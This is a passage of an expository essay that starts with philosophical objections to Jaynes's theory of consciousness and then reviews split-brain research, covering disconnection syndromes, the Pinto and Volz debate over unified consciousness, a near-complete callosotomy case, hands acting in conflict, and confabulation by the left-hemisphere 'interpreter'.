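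The reply may work for some kinds of consciousness, or self, but it fails for phenomenal consciousness, because a child with a toothache doesn't need the concept of pain to hurt. Block argues that culture can change an experience without having created it, just as going barefoot or wearing high heels changes people's feet, though culture didn't invent feet. Dennett objects that this relies on a distinction he rejects, between having an experience and having information available for thought and action. Block answers that rejecting the distinction wouldn't help, because a dog also uses what it sees to guide what it does, and didn't learn to do so from a culture.

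The reply is partly right about self-consciousness, because a concept is part of that ability. A girl who thinks "carry me, my leg hurts" must have some concept of herself, but she can have it without a concept of consciousness. The comparison with money also can't show whether she needs other people to acquire a concept of herself.

The reply works best for the narrative self. Nobody could have thought of her life as a career before there were careers, or seen himself as a repentant sinner without the idea of sin. Block accepts examples of this kind but finds them banal. He has a point about any single concept, but a whole new vocabulary for hidden motives and inner conflict could greatly change how people understand their lives. Block himself suggests that Freud's ideas made people more introspective in some respects than their grandparents.

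Being a person is also like baseball in that it depends on a practice, in this case holding people to account. Jaynes thought that people in Hammurabi's time deserved neither credit nor blame for what they did, but Hammurabi's subjects had such a practice.

### What survives without the voices

The brain model is the easiest part to give up. Jaynes called it "not at all a necessary part" of the theory, and people could have heard the voices whichever side of the brain produced them. But the model depends on the voices, because they are all it explains. The dates depend on them too, since 1400 BC matters only if that is when people stopped hearing the gods.

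Dennett would discard both the brain model and the hallucinations. He compares what is left of Jaynes's theory to a change of software, in which new concepts reorganised people's minds while their brains stayed the same. He admits that such a change would leave few traces, but insists that "something like what he [Jaynes] proposes has to be right". That claim is too strong, because although people must have begun to tell stories about themselves at some point after language began, they may have done so gradually, in many places, and long before anyone could write. Sleutels (2006), in *Greek Zombies*, examines the intuition that a recent change in the human mind is absurd. Even if the idea is not absurd, it needs better evidence than Jaynes found.

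The claim that people build part of the self out of language doesn't depend on Jaynes's claims about hallucinated voices or about when consciousness began. It is also easier to test than Jaynes feared the weaker version of his theory would be, because researchers can watch children learn to talk about their minds, as he himself proposed. Their findings so far support the claim for the narrative self and, less firmly, for some aspects of self-consciousness.

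## What stops passing between the hemispheres when the brain is split?

Jaynes based his picture of one hemisphere commanding the other partly on experiments with split-brain patients. These patients are better evidence than the *Iliad* about how the parts of a mind behave when they are not integrated, because researchers can test them. If a person's unity depends on the two halves of the brain exchanging information, cutting the connection should cause measurable failures. It does, but researchers still disagree about how extensive these failures are and why they are so hard to notice outside the laboratory.

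### Crossed wiring

Each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite side of the body and of the space around it. When a woman looks straight at a clock on the wall, signals from everything to the left of the clock, her left visual field, go to her right hemisphere, and signals from everything to the right go to her left hemisphere. Each eye takes in both sides, so closing one eye doesn't stop visual signals from reaching either hemisphere.

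Touch and movement also cross over. The right hemisphere receives signals from the fingers of the left hand and controls their movement. The separation is less strict for the upper arm, which both hemispheres help to move, and for hearing, because each ear connects to both. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere alone. So if the woman closes her eyes and feels a key in her left hand, she can say "key" only if information passes from her right hemisphere to her left.

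Information normally passes between the hemispheres through the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining them, which contains more than 200 million fibres. Those towards the front of the bundle mostly join areas at the front of the brain, and those towards the back join areas at the back. Anatomists associate the rearmost part, called the splenium, mainly with vision, and the part just in front of it with touch.

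Surgeons began cutting the corpus callosum in the 1940s to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. This operation, called a callosotomy, is now rare. In some patients surgeons also cut smaller bundles of nerve fibers that join the hemispheres, but they always leave the deeper parts of the brain connected.

At first the operation seemed to have no mental side effects. In *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (1977), the American neuroscientist Roger Sperry recalls that extensive testing in the 1940s found no consistent symptoms. He and his colleagues then studied cats and monkeys that had undergone similar surgery. In a 1962 experiment, Colwyn Trevarthen used polarising filters to show a monkey's two hemispheres different shapes in the same place at the same time. One hemisphere learned to choose circles and avoid crosses while the other learned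 the reverse, both from the same series of choices and rewards.

### A trial from the 1960s

Sperry, his student Michael Gazzaniga and the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen then looked for similar effects in human patients. To show a picture to only one hemisphere, an experimenter asks the patient to stare at a dot, flashes the picture well to one side of it, and removes it before the patient's eyes can move. To test touch in one hemisphere, the experimenter puts an object in one of the patient's hands, out of sight.

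Suppose the experimenter flashes a picture of a spoon to the left of the dot:

1. The picture reaches only the patient's right hemisphere.
2. The experimenter asks what she saw. Her left hemisphere controls her speech but has received no picture, and she says she saw nothing.
3. The experimenter asks her to reach behind a screen with her left hand and pick out the matching object. Her right hemisphere has received the picture, feels the objects and controls the hand, and she picks out a spoon.
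4. The experimenter asks what she is holding. Touch from her left hand also goes to her right hemisphere, so she can't say.

If the picture appears on the right instead, she says "spoon" at once. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives a similar example from Michael Miller, a psychologist who studied under Gazzaniga. A patient holding a comb in the left hand with both eyes closed can't name the comb, but runs it through their hair when told to use it.

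This pattern is called a disconnection syndrome. The patient succeeds when a task stays within one hemisphere and fails when information has to cross to the other. The successes matter as much as the failures because they help rule out other explanations. If the patient couldn't find the spoon with her left hand either, she might have poor sight on that side or not have understood the task.

The right hemisphere also has to understand the instructions. Eran Zaidel tested two patients using a contact lens that blocked half of their view, which let them study pictures for up to half an hour. On a test of matching spoken words to pictures, their right hemispheres scored like a typical eleven-year-old and a typical sixteen-year-old, only two years behind their left hemispheres. But their right hemispheres did much worse with words in a series, so patients may fail some complicated tasks because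 the right hemisphere doesn't understand the instructions.

Sperry concluded that the surgery leaves "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium", though other researchers and philosophers dispute that count. He also noted that the separation was incomplete. Emotions, for instance, spread quickly from one hemisphere to the other, presumably through the brainstem.

### What still gets across

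Later experiments found that more than emotion passes between the hemispheres. According to de Haan and colleagues, whose review brought together researchers from both sides of the debate, all the split-brain patients tested can indicate whether something has appeared anywhere in view, and where, with either hand or in words. So when earlier patients said they had seen "nothing" on the left, some may have meant that they had seen something but couldn't identify it.

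Patients can also combine certain kinds of information from the two visual fields. When a tilted line appears on each side with a gap between them, patients can accurately judge whether the lines would meet if extended or run parallel. In another task, two dots appear one after the other, which can make a single dot seem to jump. Patients can tell this apparent motion from dots that appear together or too far apart in time to seem like one moving dot, even when one dot is on the left and the other on the right.

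Most split-brain patients can't tell whether a shape or object pictured on the left matches one pictured on the right, though they can compare two pictures on the same side. Zohar Eviatar and Eran Zaidel found that patients could identify a letter on either side using either hand, but mostly couldn't say whether a letter on the left matched one on the right. They were a little like George Sperling's viewers, who could report any one row of a grid but not the whole grid.

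Another complication comes from a 1972 experiment in which Jerre Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry showed patients the left half of one face joined to the right half of another. Each hemisphere received only half a face, and patients didn't notice anything wrong. They usually named the face on the right when asked to name what they saw, but usually picked the face on the left when asked to find it in a set of pictures. If each hemisphere could control only the opposite hand, patients should have picked the face on the left only when they pointed with the left hand, but they tended to pick it with either hand.

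### Pinto's two patients

Yair Pinto, a psychologist in Amsterdam, wanted to know how much the responding hand matters. Earlier reports had described the classic pattern without measuring how strong it was, according to *Conscious unity, split perception*, an Oxford University Press blog post about Pinto's research. A patient who always failed when using the right hand to report pictures on the left would be better evidence of two separate agents than one who usually failed.

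In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), Pinto, David Neville and colleagues reported on two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, as scans confirmed. In five experiments, the patients indicated whether a shape or picture had appeared, where it was, which way it was turned or what it was. They also compared shapes and pictures. They answered sometimes with the left hand, sometimes with the right and sometimes in words.

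Pinto and colleagues found that patients noticed shapes and pictures anywhere in view, identified and located them well above chance, and did about equally well however they responded. On the classic view, patients should do much better with the left hand than with the right hand or in words for pictures on the left, and the reverse for pictures on the right.

Still, neither patient could compare pictures across the midline, so their brains hadn't simply recovered. Their performance also depended heavily on which side a picture appeared on. In one comparison, a patient was better at matching pictures to one another when they were on the left, and much better at matching them to words when they were on the right. The difference was the same whether the patient answered with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud.

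The patients also rated their confidence, because someone might guess correctly without consciously seeing anything, as people with blindsight do. Even when the patients were highly confident, how they responded made no difference. *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* (Neuroskeptic) quotes the patients, known as DDC and DDV, as reporting that they saw everything in front of them, controlled their whole body and felt as unified as before the operation.

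Pinto and colleagues concluded that a split-brain patient is one conscious agent whose perception is divided. Pinto told the University of Amsterdam that the patients' hemispheres might exchange only about one bit per second, or one answer to a yes-or-no question. This makes the results surprising, but it also suggests a different explanation, which is that a little information is enough to pick the right answer when there are only a few to choose from. Choosing between eight digits, for example, takes three yes-or-no answers.

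### Three ways around the cut

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the unity that remains. Information may pass through pathways below the cortex, each hemisphere may be able to control the hand on its own side, and the hemispheres may exchange information through cross-cueing. All three explanations could be partly true.

There is good evidence that pathways below the cortex still connect the hemispheres. One candidate is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. In 1968, Trevarthen concluded from work on split-brain monkeys that midbrain connections may transfer information about where things are. In people whose corpus callosum has been cut, painful stimulation of one hand still activates sensory areas in both hemispheres. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a brain-scanning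 study of callosotomy patients, describes one scanned four decades after surgery. Activity in some areas still rose and fell together in both hemispheres, and the patient could match shapes across the midline, which most split-brain patients can't do.

These pathways could well carry information about location and movement, but it is less clear that they could carry enough detail for a patient to tell a spoon from a fork. They are also intact in all patients, so their presence alone can't explain why some patients succeed at tasks that others fail.

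If each hemisphere can control the hand on its own side, that would explain some results without any information crossing between them. For example, if the right hemisphere can move the right arm well enough to point, a patient who points with the right hand to something on the left may be using the right hemisphere for both seeing and pointing. In experiments with a patient known as JW, the two hemispheres apparently took turns using the left hand to draw. When experimenters showed the word "arrow" to one hemisphere and "bow" to the other, JW drew a bow and arrow, which looked as if the two words had combined. But when they showed "hot" and "dog", JW drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never a hot dog.

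But de Haan and colleagues caution that no one has shown that a hemisphere can purposefully control the hand on its own side without help. This explanation also can't account for how Pinto's patients described in words what appeared on the left, since speech normally depends on the left hemisphere.

Cross-cueing could help explain that. In cross-cueing, one hemisphere passes information to the other through outward signs, such as small movements of the eyes or face. For example, if something appears on the left and the patient's eyes start to move towards it, the left hemisphere can detect the movement and use it to answer. The movements may be too small for an experimenter to notice, and the patient may be unaware of them.

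*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018), a letter responding to Pinto's study, describes a patient, LB, who did something similar deliberately. An experimenter flashed one number at a time, from 2 to 9, on LB's left. LB could say which number it was, but took steadily longer as the numbers got larger. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out". Even when there were only two possible numbers, he and another patient took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to answer if the number was on the left than if it was on the right.

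So a correct answer doesn't prove that the picture reached LB's left hemisphere, which may have received only a signal to stop counting. Volz and colleagues admit that they don't know whether this signal came from tiny muscle movements or from a pathway deep in the brain. If it came from a deep pathway, cross-cueing would be hard to distinguish from the first explanation.

Cross-cueing is also one way unity could be learned. Pinto's patients had surgery decades before the tests, and since then they had had to cross roads and avoid walking into doors without normal communication between their hemispheres. They might have become very quick at using cues, which could let their hemispheres work together.

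Pinto and colleagues replied that cross-cueing should take time, but that their patients located things about as quickly with either hand. Volz and colleagues answered that long practice could make cross-cueing very fast, and that Pinto's team hadn't reported response times for the experiments in which patients spoke. That is a fair criticism of those experiments. But if cross-cueing can be invisible, unconscious and almost as fast as normal brain activity, it is very hard to rule out. To test it properly, researchers would have to record eye movements, muscle activity and response times, and use pictures that the patient couldn't identify from a few simple cues.

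The two groups also describe the same results differently. Volz and colleagues say that when the picture and the response involved different hemispheres, Pinto's patient could report where something was but not what it was. They think cross-cueing predicts this, because a glance can indicate a place more easily than an object. Pinto and colleagues say that their patients identified things well above chance with every kind of response. Performance above chance can still be far from perfect, so a patient who transferred some information about an object between hemispheres might fit both descriptions.

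Volz and colleagues rely more on tasks in which split-brain patients do better than other people. In 1985 Jeffrey Holtzman and Gazzaniga showed people two sequences of patterns, one on each side. Patients could remember both, but people with an intact corpus callosum couldn't. In 1994 Steven Luck and colleagues found that patients searched for a target about twice as fast when the display was spread across both visual fields as when it was all on one side, while people without the surgery were no faster.

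These advantages are hard to explain as misunderstanding or lack of effort, and are strong evidence that two processes can run at once without interfering. Pinto and colleagues objected that healthy people also do better in some other experiments when a display is divided between the two sides, yet nobody concludes that they have two streams of consciousness. Evidence of separate processing therefore does not necessarily mean that experience is divided too.

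### One centimetre of fibres

If cutting the corpus callosum causes the failures, we might expect cutting most of it to cause most of them. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested this with four patients in Germany in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. Three patients, known as TJ, LJ and NR, had the whole corpus callosum cut. The surgeon had intended to do the same for the fourth, BT, but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of the splenium uncut.

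Since the splenium mainly connects visual areas, Bekir and colleagues expected BT to do well on visual tasks and fail the others. They used simple bedside tests. In one, the patient looked at the experimenter's nose and said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up to one side. In another, the patient wore a blindfold and named objects such as a fork or a ball by touch.

The clearest results come from a test of where patients felt a touch. The experimenter lightly touched a spot on one of the blindfolded patient's fingers. In some trials the patient pointed to the spot with the thumb of the same hand, and in others the patient pointed to the matching spot on the other hand. BT and LJ raised the matching finger instead of pointing to it.

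TJ got 26 out of 26 right within a hand, but only 4 out of 30 between hands. Bekir and colleagues summarise such results with a disconnection score, which is the proportion correct within a hemisphere minus the proportion correct between hemispheres. For TJ:

26/26 − 4/30 = 1.00 − 0.13 = 0.87

BT got 10 out of 10 in both conditions, so his score was 1.00 − 1.00 = 0.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Months from surgery to first test | Within a hand | Between hands | Disconnection score |
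|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 70 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 34 | 26/26 | 4/30 | 0.87 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 26 | 3/4 | 0/3 | 0.75 |
| NR | Completely cut | 6 | 7/8 | 3/8 | 0.50 |

Even a completely disconnected patient would be expected to score below 1, because patients can guess. TJ had four fingers to choose from, so if no information crossed, she should still have been right about a quarter of the time, giving an expected score of 0.75. Her actual score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean she was more disconnected than someone who scored 0.75.

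TJ's result is convincing because it rests on 56 trials and because she did so well within each hand. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she insisted she felt nothing. Yet she could easily locate touches on that hand with its own thumb. She also followed only 4 of 12 spoken instructions to make gestures with her left hand, but copied all 9 gestures the experimenter demonstrated, so she could move the hand as required.

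BT, by contrast, did well on every test. In 9 out of 10 trials, he correctly judged whether the experimenter was holding up the same number of fingers on both sides. He named four of the five objects in his left hand and all five in his right. His surgery had still reduced his drop seizures, in which people suddenly fall, by 98%.

Some of the other comparisons are much weaker. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, one fewer than BT. Bekir and colleagues counted NR's result as no better than chance (p = 0.058) and BT's as better than chance (p = 0.007), so a single object separated a disconnected patient from an apparently normal one. They set chance at one in five because there were five objects, but a patient who didn't know what the objects were would have been much less likely to guess correctly. If NR didn't know them, his three correct answers suggest that some information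 did get across.

NR also arranged coloured blocks into patterns with either hand and made most gestures on command with his left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that he may have practised similar tasks in rehabilitation, or that both his hemispheres may have some of the relevant abilities. The effects differed considerably even among three patients who had the same surgery.

The tests were also short, with only seven trials of the touch test for LJ and three finger-counting trials on each side for TJ. Bekir and colleagues stopped some tasks early when patients became frustrated. They also didn't ask patients to indicate the number of fingers with the left hand, so when patients failed to name a number shown on the left, the problem could have been seeing it rather than saying it.

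BT's results are still hard to dismiss, because a patient is unlikely to get 10 out of 10 by chance. It is harder to explain why he did so well. Earlier patients with only the splenium left had some disconnection symptoms when researchers tested them within about six months of surgery. BT had almost six years to adapt, but nobody tested him soon after his operation, so he may never have had any symptoms. The earlier patients may also have had less of the splenium left than he did. Bekir and colleagues suggest that there could be a threshold below which the remaining fibres can't support recovery.

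Sperry had already noted in 1977 that animals could still combine information from both hemispheres if surgeons left a one-centimetre strand intact at the back of the corpus callosum. He estimated that such a strand contained several hundred thousand fibres, a tiny fraction of the total.

### What the scans add

Brain scans suggest how BT's remaining fibres may help. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. Functional connectivity between the hemispheres was widely disrupted in patients with a complete callosotomy but largely preserved in those who still had some of the corpus callosum, including BT.

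This was true even of areas whose direct connections the surgeon had cut. Miller told Fernandez that BT's brain looked "fully synchronized" and that the team had found signs of unusual routes running from the front of the brain to the back. Signals between the two frontal lobes may now travel to the back, cross through the splenium and return to the front. But synchronised activity doesn't show what information the signals carry, and the team hasn't yet traced the route in detail.

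The scans also suggest that deeper pathways alone are not enough to prevent disconnection. Bekir and colleagues point out that those pathways were intact in all four patients, but only BT showed no disconnection. This argument is good for the first few years after surgery but weaker for someone like the patient scanned after four decades, whose deeper pathways had much longer to adapt.

### The debate in 2026

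Both sides presented their evidence at a conference in March 2026. Miller reports in the session's abstracts, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, 2026), that some of the German patients did a computerised version of Pinto's task while a device tracked their eyes. The results showed "no indication of a unified control system across hemispheres".

Eye tracking matters because a patient who glances towards a picture on the left can bring it into the right visual field, where it reaches the left hemisphere. If that had happened in Pinto's experiments, the patients could have described the picture without any information passing between the hemispheres. But Miller's abstract doesn't include the number of patients or their scores, so it's unclear how much Miller's results differed from Pinto's.

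Edward de Haan, who worked with Pinto on the original study, defended its findings. He again reported that the two patients could respond to things anywhere in view with either hand or in words, and that this held when they were highly confident. The confidence ratings help rule out blind guessing, but not cross-cueing, because LB may have been sure of his answer once a number stood out.

De Haan's conclusion was slightly more cautious in 2026 than in 2017. The 2017 paper said that the surgery "does not create two independent conscious perceivers", while the 2026 abstract said that it "does not necessarily create" two independent conscious agents. The newer wording allows for the possibility that some patients are more divided than others.

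The two groups of patients may really be different. Pinto's had lived with separated hemispheres for decades, while the German patients with complete callosotomies had lived with them for six months to three years when Bekir and colleagues tested them. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks*, had already raised the possibility that the split is real but temporary. If so, Pinto's patients could have learned to overcome divisions that TJ still has. Any such recovery was incomplete, though, because they still couldn't compare pictures across the midline.

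Miller's team has begun following patients over time. If TJ eventually learns to point with her right hand to a spot touched on her left, recordings of her eyes, muscles and brain could help show whether she is using cues or a new route through the brain. If she never does, the difference between her and Pinto's patients will need another explanation, such as how their brains were organised before surgery. Few people now have the operation, so researchers may have to settle the question with a handful of patients.

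## How do the separated hemispheres pursue goals and explain what they do?

In the first months after split-brain surgery, some patients' hands work against each other. One patient would turn on a tap with the right hand, and the left hand would turn it off. Another complained that the left hand took away a cigarette the patient was still smoking. Such behaviour looks as if the two hemispheres have different goals. Patients also have to explain movements they didn't intend.

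### Hands that undo each other's work

Dahlia Zaidel, in *A View of the World from a Split-Brain Perspective*, reports that patients who had surgery in California made such remarks mainly in the first few months, though milder conflicts could last several years. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, describes the same lasting "trouble with the left hand". The hand unbuttons a shirt the patient is trying to button, or takes things the patient doesn't want from a supermarket shelf. Patients know the hand is theirs and that something is wrong. It is unclear how many patients have these problems, because most of the evidence is anecdotes about individuals.

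Strokes that damage the corpus callosum can have similar effects. *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum*, a study of arm movements, describes a woman, MS, who would open her wardrobe with one hand while the other shut it. Two and a half years after her stroke, the conflicts had mostly stopped but occasionally returned under stress.

A hand that shuts a wardrobe may be carrying out a rival plan, such as keeping the clothes inside, or it may just be responding to an open door out of habit. Normally, the hemisphere in charge of a task may use the corpus callosum to stop the other from acting too. If damage removes that restraint, the second hand could start an action that fits the situation but not the task. This would explain why conflicts seem to occur most often when an action has an obvious alternative, such as opening or closing a bottle.

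One patient's symptoms show that an unwanted movement may need little planning. *A new sign of callosal disconnection syndrome* (2002) describes a woman who had bleeding in the corpus callosum. When someone asked her to make a movement with one hand, the other would automatically make it. This movement served the goal she had been given, so it was unwanted without being part of a rival plan.

A hand that kept pursuing the same result in different ways would be evidence of a rival plan. If MS held the wardrobe open with her foot, for example, the other hand might try to pull her foot away. Anecdotes rarely include this sort of detail. Laboratory tests suggest that the hemispheres can compete for control. Levy (1970) found that the right hemisphere could express a little language but the left often prevented it from doing so. This shows that one hemisphere can block the other, though not that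 they have different goals.

Schechter found only one study of split-brain patients' daily lives. In it, Ferguson, Rayport and Corrie (1985) had an observer follow six patients for a few days and interview their families. All six behaved oddly in ways that the researchers attributed to the surgery. Magnus Wijkander (2025) writes in *Split-Brain: Two Selves in One?* that some needed an hour or two to get dressed and several hours to shop for groceries. Someone might set out to buy eggs and end up with milk, or deliver a letter to the wrong place.

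Ferguson and colleagues tentatively suggested that continuing conflict between the hemispheres might explain some of this. Poor memory might also explain some of it. Dahlia Zaidel found that the Californian patients had poor memory for recent events and trouble finding a parked car, and someone who went out for eggs could come home with milk simply because they forgot what they wanted. But she also says that these patients generally carried out their intentions normally, and could still cook, cycle and swim. The two groups may really have differed, since different surgeons operated on them. It may also matter that the patients had learned to cycle and swim before surgery, whereas shopping and choosing clothes require new decisions each time.

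### Feeling two intentions at once

Some patients with a damaged corpus callosum say they feel the conflict themselves. *Conflict of intentions due to callosal disconnection* (Nishikawa et al., 2001) describes a 41-year-old construction worker who had a stroke. At first his hands opposed each other. He would open a sliding door with his right hand and close it with his left, over and over, until he called his wife to help him through.

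This almost stopped within about two months, but by then he had begun to halt on the stairs for ten to twenty minutes at a time. He explained that he froze "because a wish to descend came into my mind". A doctor once found him stepping back and forth in a hospital corridor with a washbowl. He wanted both to take a bath and to go to the toilet, couldn't choose, and finally went to the toilet carrying the bowl.

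The second patient, a maintenance worker, got stuck at the top of a stepladder because he wanted both to come down and not to. The third, a waitress who had had two operations for a brain tumour, sat in front of her clothes for hours before going out. She gave evasive answers when asked whether she had several intentions at once, and said her original desire disappeared as soon as she tried to act on it. Nishikawa and colleagues also found four similar cases in older reports. One, described by the neurologist Andrew Akelaitis in the 1940s, was a woman who set off to open a window and found herself walking to the door.

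Unlike conflicts between the hands, these conflicts affect the whole body. The man on the stairs didn't have one leg going up and the other going down. They also began later, at least four weeks after the damage, and rarely occurred when patients did something familiar or followed instructions. The maintenance worker had trouble when he thought about what to do, but not when he acted without thinking.

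Six of the seven patients still had part of the corpus callosum. Nishikawa and colleagues suggest that each hemisphere may have produced its own tendency to act, and that the remaining fibres carried enough information for the patient to become aware of both. If they are right, feeling torn is a sign that the hemispheres are still partly connected. A patient whose hemispheres were more completely separated might have the same two tendencies but be aware of only one, and the other would appear only as an unwanted movement.

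This is speculative, because nobody observed one desire arising in each hemisphere. People with undamaged brains also hesitate between a bath and the toilet, though not for twenty minutes. All three patients had low IQ scores, between 62 and 85, and it isn't known whether they had scored higher before their illness. They might have been unusually bad at settling an ordinary conflict between desires.

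An instruction from someone else often ended the conflict. When somebody encouraged him, for example, the maintenance worker could do what he had first intended. Other people can therefore help a divided patient act as one, at least briefly, perhaps because a clear instruction leaves fewer alternatives to choose between.

### A guessing game

In 1982 Donald and Valerie MacKay published an experiment in which one patient's speech and left hand worked together. The patient was JW, who had drawn a fire and a dog instead of a hot dog. The experimenters flashed a digit on his left, so it reached his right hemisphere. JW then guessed the digit aloud. His left hand pointed up if the digit was higher than his guess and down if it was lower, and these signals helped him say the right one.

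JW seems to have been telling himself something he didn't know. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests two agents, one controlling his speech and the other his left hand. But they also offer another interpretation, in which JW knew the number all along and had trouble saying it. The game would then have helped him find the word, much as someone who can't think of a name may recognise it when a friend lists possibilities.

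Both interpretations predict that JW would name the number after a few hints, so his success doesn't show which is right. The experimenters could have learned more by asking him, before the first hint, to say whether the number was odd. If he knew the number and lacked only its name, he should usually have answered correctly. The experimenters would also have had to rule out cross-cueing.

The MacKays used the experiment to challenge Sperry's claim that such patients have "two free wills". They distinguished between carrying out a goal and deciding which goals are worth having. A pianist's hands, for example, can play different parts of the same piece. JW's hemispheres exchanged information and instructions, but the MacKays saw no sign that each had its own priorities. However, the game was a poor test of this because the hemispheres could reach its goal only by cooperating.

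### What P.S. wanted to be

Donald MacKay had argued that a split brain shouldn't count as a split mind unless each half could assign its own values and set its own goals. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, tried to meet this standard with a boy known as P.S. He was unusual among split-brain patients because his right hemisphere understood a lot of language and could answer questions by spelling words with Scrabble letters, though it couldn't speak.

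An experimenter asked P.S. questions aloud, replacing the important part of each with the word "blank", and then flashed the missing words on his left for no more than 150 milliseconds. For example, the experimenter said "Who blank?" and flashed "are you", so only the boy's right hemisphere received the whole question. He could never say which words had appeared, but he answered by arranging letters, mostly with his left hand.

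He answered that question by spelling his name, "Paul". He spelled "Liz" for his favourite girl and "car" for his hobby. For his favourite person he spelled "Henry Wi Fozi", which seems to combine the actor Henry Winkler with Fonzie, the television character Winkler played. Asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but he said aloud that he would be a draftsman.

P.S. also rated words, which the experimenters flashed to one hemisphere at a time. In the first test he rated 16 words from 1 for good to 7 for bad, and his ratings were consistently more negative when the words reached his right hemisphere. About a month later he rated another set on a five-point scale of liking. This time the two hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of the 16 words, differed by one point on three, and differed by three points on "dope".

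LeDoux and colleagues noticed that P.S. was calm on the day the ratings matched and hard to manage on the day they didn't. They suggested that disagreement between his hemispheres had made him anxious, but two days are too few to establish a pattern. He might have been in a bad mood for some other reason, and that mood might have affected one set of ratings more than the other. The tests also used different scales and some different words.

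The two career plans conflict less than they first appear to. In the second test, his hemispheres' ratings of "drafting" were only one point apart, which gives no sign that one hated the job the other wanted. A boy can also want to race cars while expecting to do something else. But his hemispheres did give different answers on the question of a job, at least, and he spelled out the racing answer from the whole alphabet instead of choosing it from a list.

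LeDoux and colleagues warned that P.S. might not be typical. He had severe seizures at about age two, apparently starting in the left side of his brain, which could be why his right hemisphere developed so much language. They presented the results only as evidence of what a right hemisphere can do.

### One upbringing in two hemispheres

Another experiment depended less on language. Sperry, Zaidel and Zaidel (1979), in *Self recognition and social awareness in the deconnected minor hemisphere*, tested two patients using the same kind of contact lens as in Eran Zaidel's language tests. The patients saw four to nine pictures at a time. The pictures showed strangers, public figures, the patients' relatives and the patients themselves. The patients pointed to the faces they recognised and also gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. Churchill got a thumbs up and Stalin a thumbs down, whichever hemisphere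 saw the picture.

Sperry and colleagues concluded that the right hemisphere's awareness of itself and of society was roughly comparable to the left's. De Haan and colleagues report that later research also found that both hemispheres can recognise a photograph of the patient's own face.

Some of what P.S. spelled out could only have come from other people. His parents gave him his name, he learned about Fonzie from television, and he had to learn to disapprove of Stalin. This is evidence that both hemispheres can have access to what people learn about themselves and their society, and that either can use it without the other. It helps explain why split-brain patients seem so ordinary, since neither hemisphere has to learn about the patient's life from scratch.

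It doesn't show that each hemisphere learned these things separately, because all these patients grew up with their hemispheres connected and information that reached one could pass to the other. It also doesn't show that the hemispheres needed other people to have a point of view at all, because the results mostly concern the content of the narrative self, such as names, heroes and ambitions.

It is harder to tell whether the right hemisphere is self-conscious. Pointing to one's own photograph may only require remembering a familiar face. The answer "Paul" is better evidence, since P.S. had to connect the words "are you" with his own name, but he had answered that question many times before. His ambition to race cars is perhaps the best evidence, because he had to think about what he himself would choose.

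The hemispheres may also differ in how much they use what a person has learned. Most adults blame someone who tries and fails to poison a friend more than someone who poisons a friend by accident. But Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues (2017) report in *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres* that split-brain patients who judged such stories in words, and so with the left hemisphere, based their judgements on the outcome rather than the intention. These patients had presumably grown up with the same ideas about blame as everyone else.

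### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

When a split-brain patient's left hand does something unexpected, the patient still describes the action as their own. Schechter points out that patients may say "I didn't mean to do that" but never say that somebody else did it.

Two of the Californian patients are partial exceptions to Schechter's observation, since they blamed a hand, though not a second person. One called her left hand "she", and the other used to slap hers lightly and call it bad when she couldn't name an object she was holding in it.

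Michael Gazzaniga's best-known experiment shows what can happen when an experimenter asks for a reason. P.S. was the patient:

1. The experimenter flashed a snow scene on his left and a chicken claw on his right. His right hemisphere received the snow and his left hemisphere the claw.
2. He then looked at a set of pictures, which both hemispheres could see, and pointed to those that went with what had appeared. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel.
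3. The experimenter asked why. His left hemisphere controlled his speech and could see both choices, but it had no information about the snow.
4. He replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter", a system in the left hemisphere that looks for explanations of what a person does and feels. *Experiments With Subjects Who Have Had Their Corpus Callosum Severed*, a teaching page, stresses that the explanation was stated as fact, not as a guess. It also describes a patient who laughed when the word "laugh" reached the right hemisphere. When the experimenters asked what was funny, the patient said, "Oh...you guys are really something."

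Another of Gazzaniga's favourite examples is less clear. Discover's *the last of the split brain patients* reports that he flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient drew a smiling face with his right hand. The left hemisphere mainly controls that hand, so either the right hemisphere helped to move it or some information about the smile had crossed to the left hemisphere. If it had crossed, we can't be sure how much the patient knew about why he had drawn a smile.

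Patients don't always invent a reason. In a similar experiment with the words "key" and "ring", a patient whose left hand has just pointed to a key may admit that he doesn't know why. He may also correctly work out that the word on the left was "key", as Schechter explains. Dahlia Zaidel saw signs of the Californian patients making things up only when experimenters asked them to name things that their left hemispheres hadn't received, never in ordinary conversation.

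P.S.'s answer was quite sensible, because his left hemisphere had seen a claw, a chicken and a shovel, and a shovel can be used to clean a chicken shed. His mistake was to sound certain. Children spend years answering adults who ask why they did something, so the habit of always giving a reason may be partly learned, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Invented reasons in ordinary people

People with intact brains also give reasons that can't be right. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. About 40% of the shoppers chose the pair furthest to the right, compared with 12% for the pair furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

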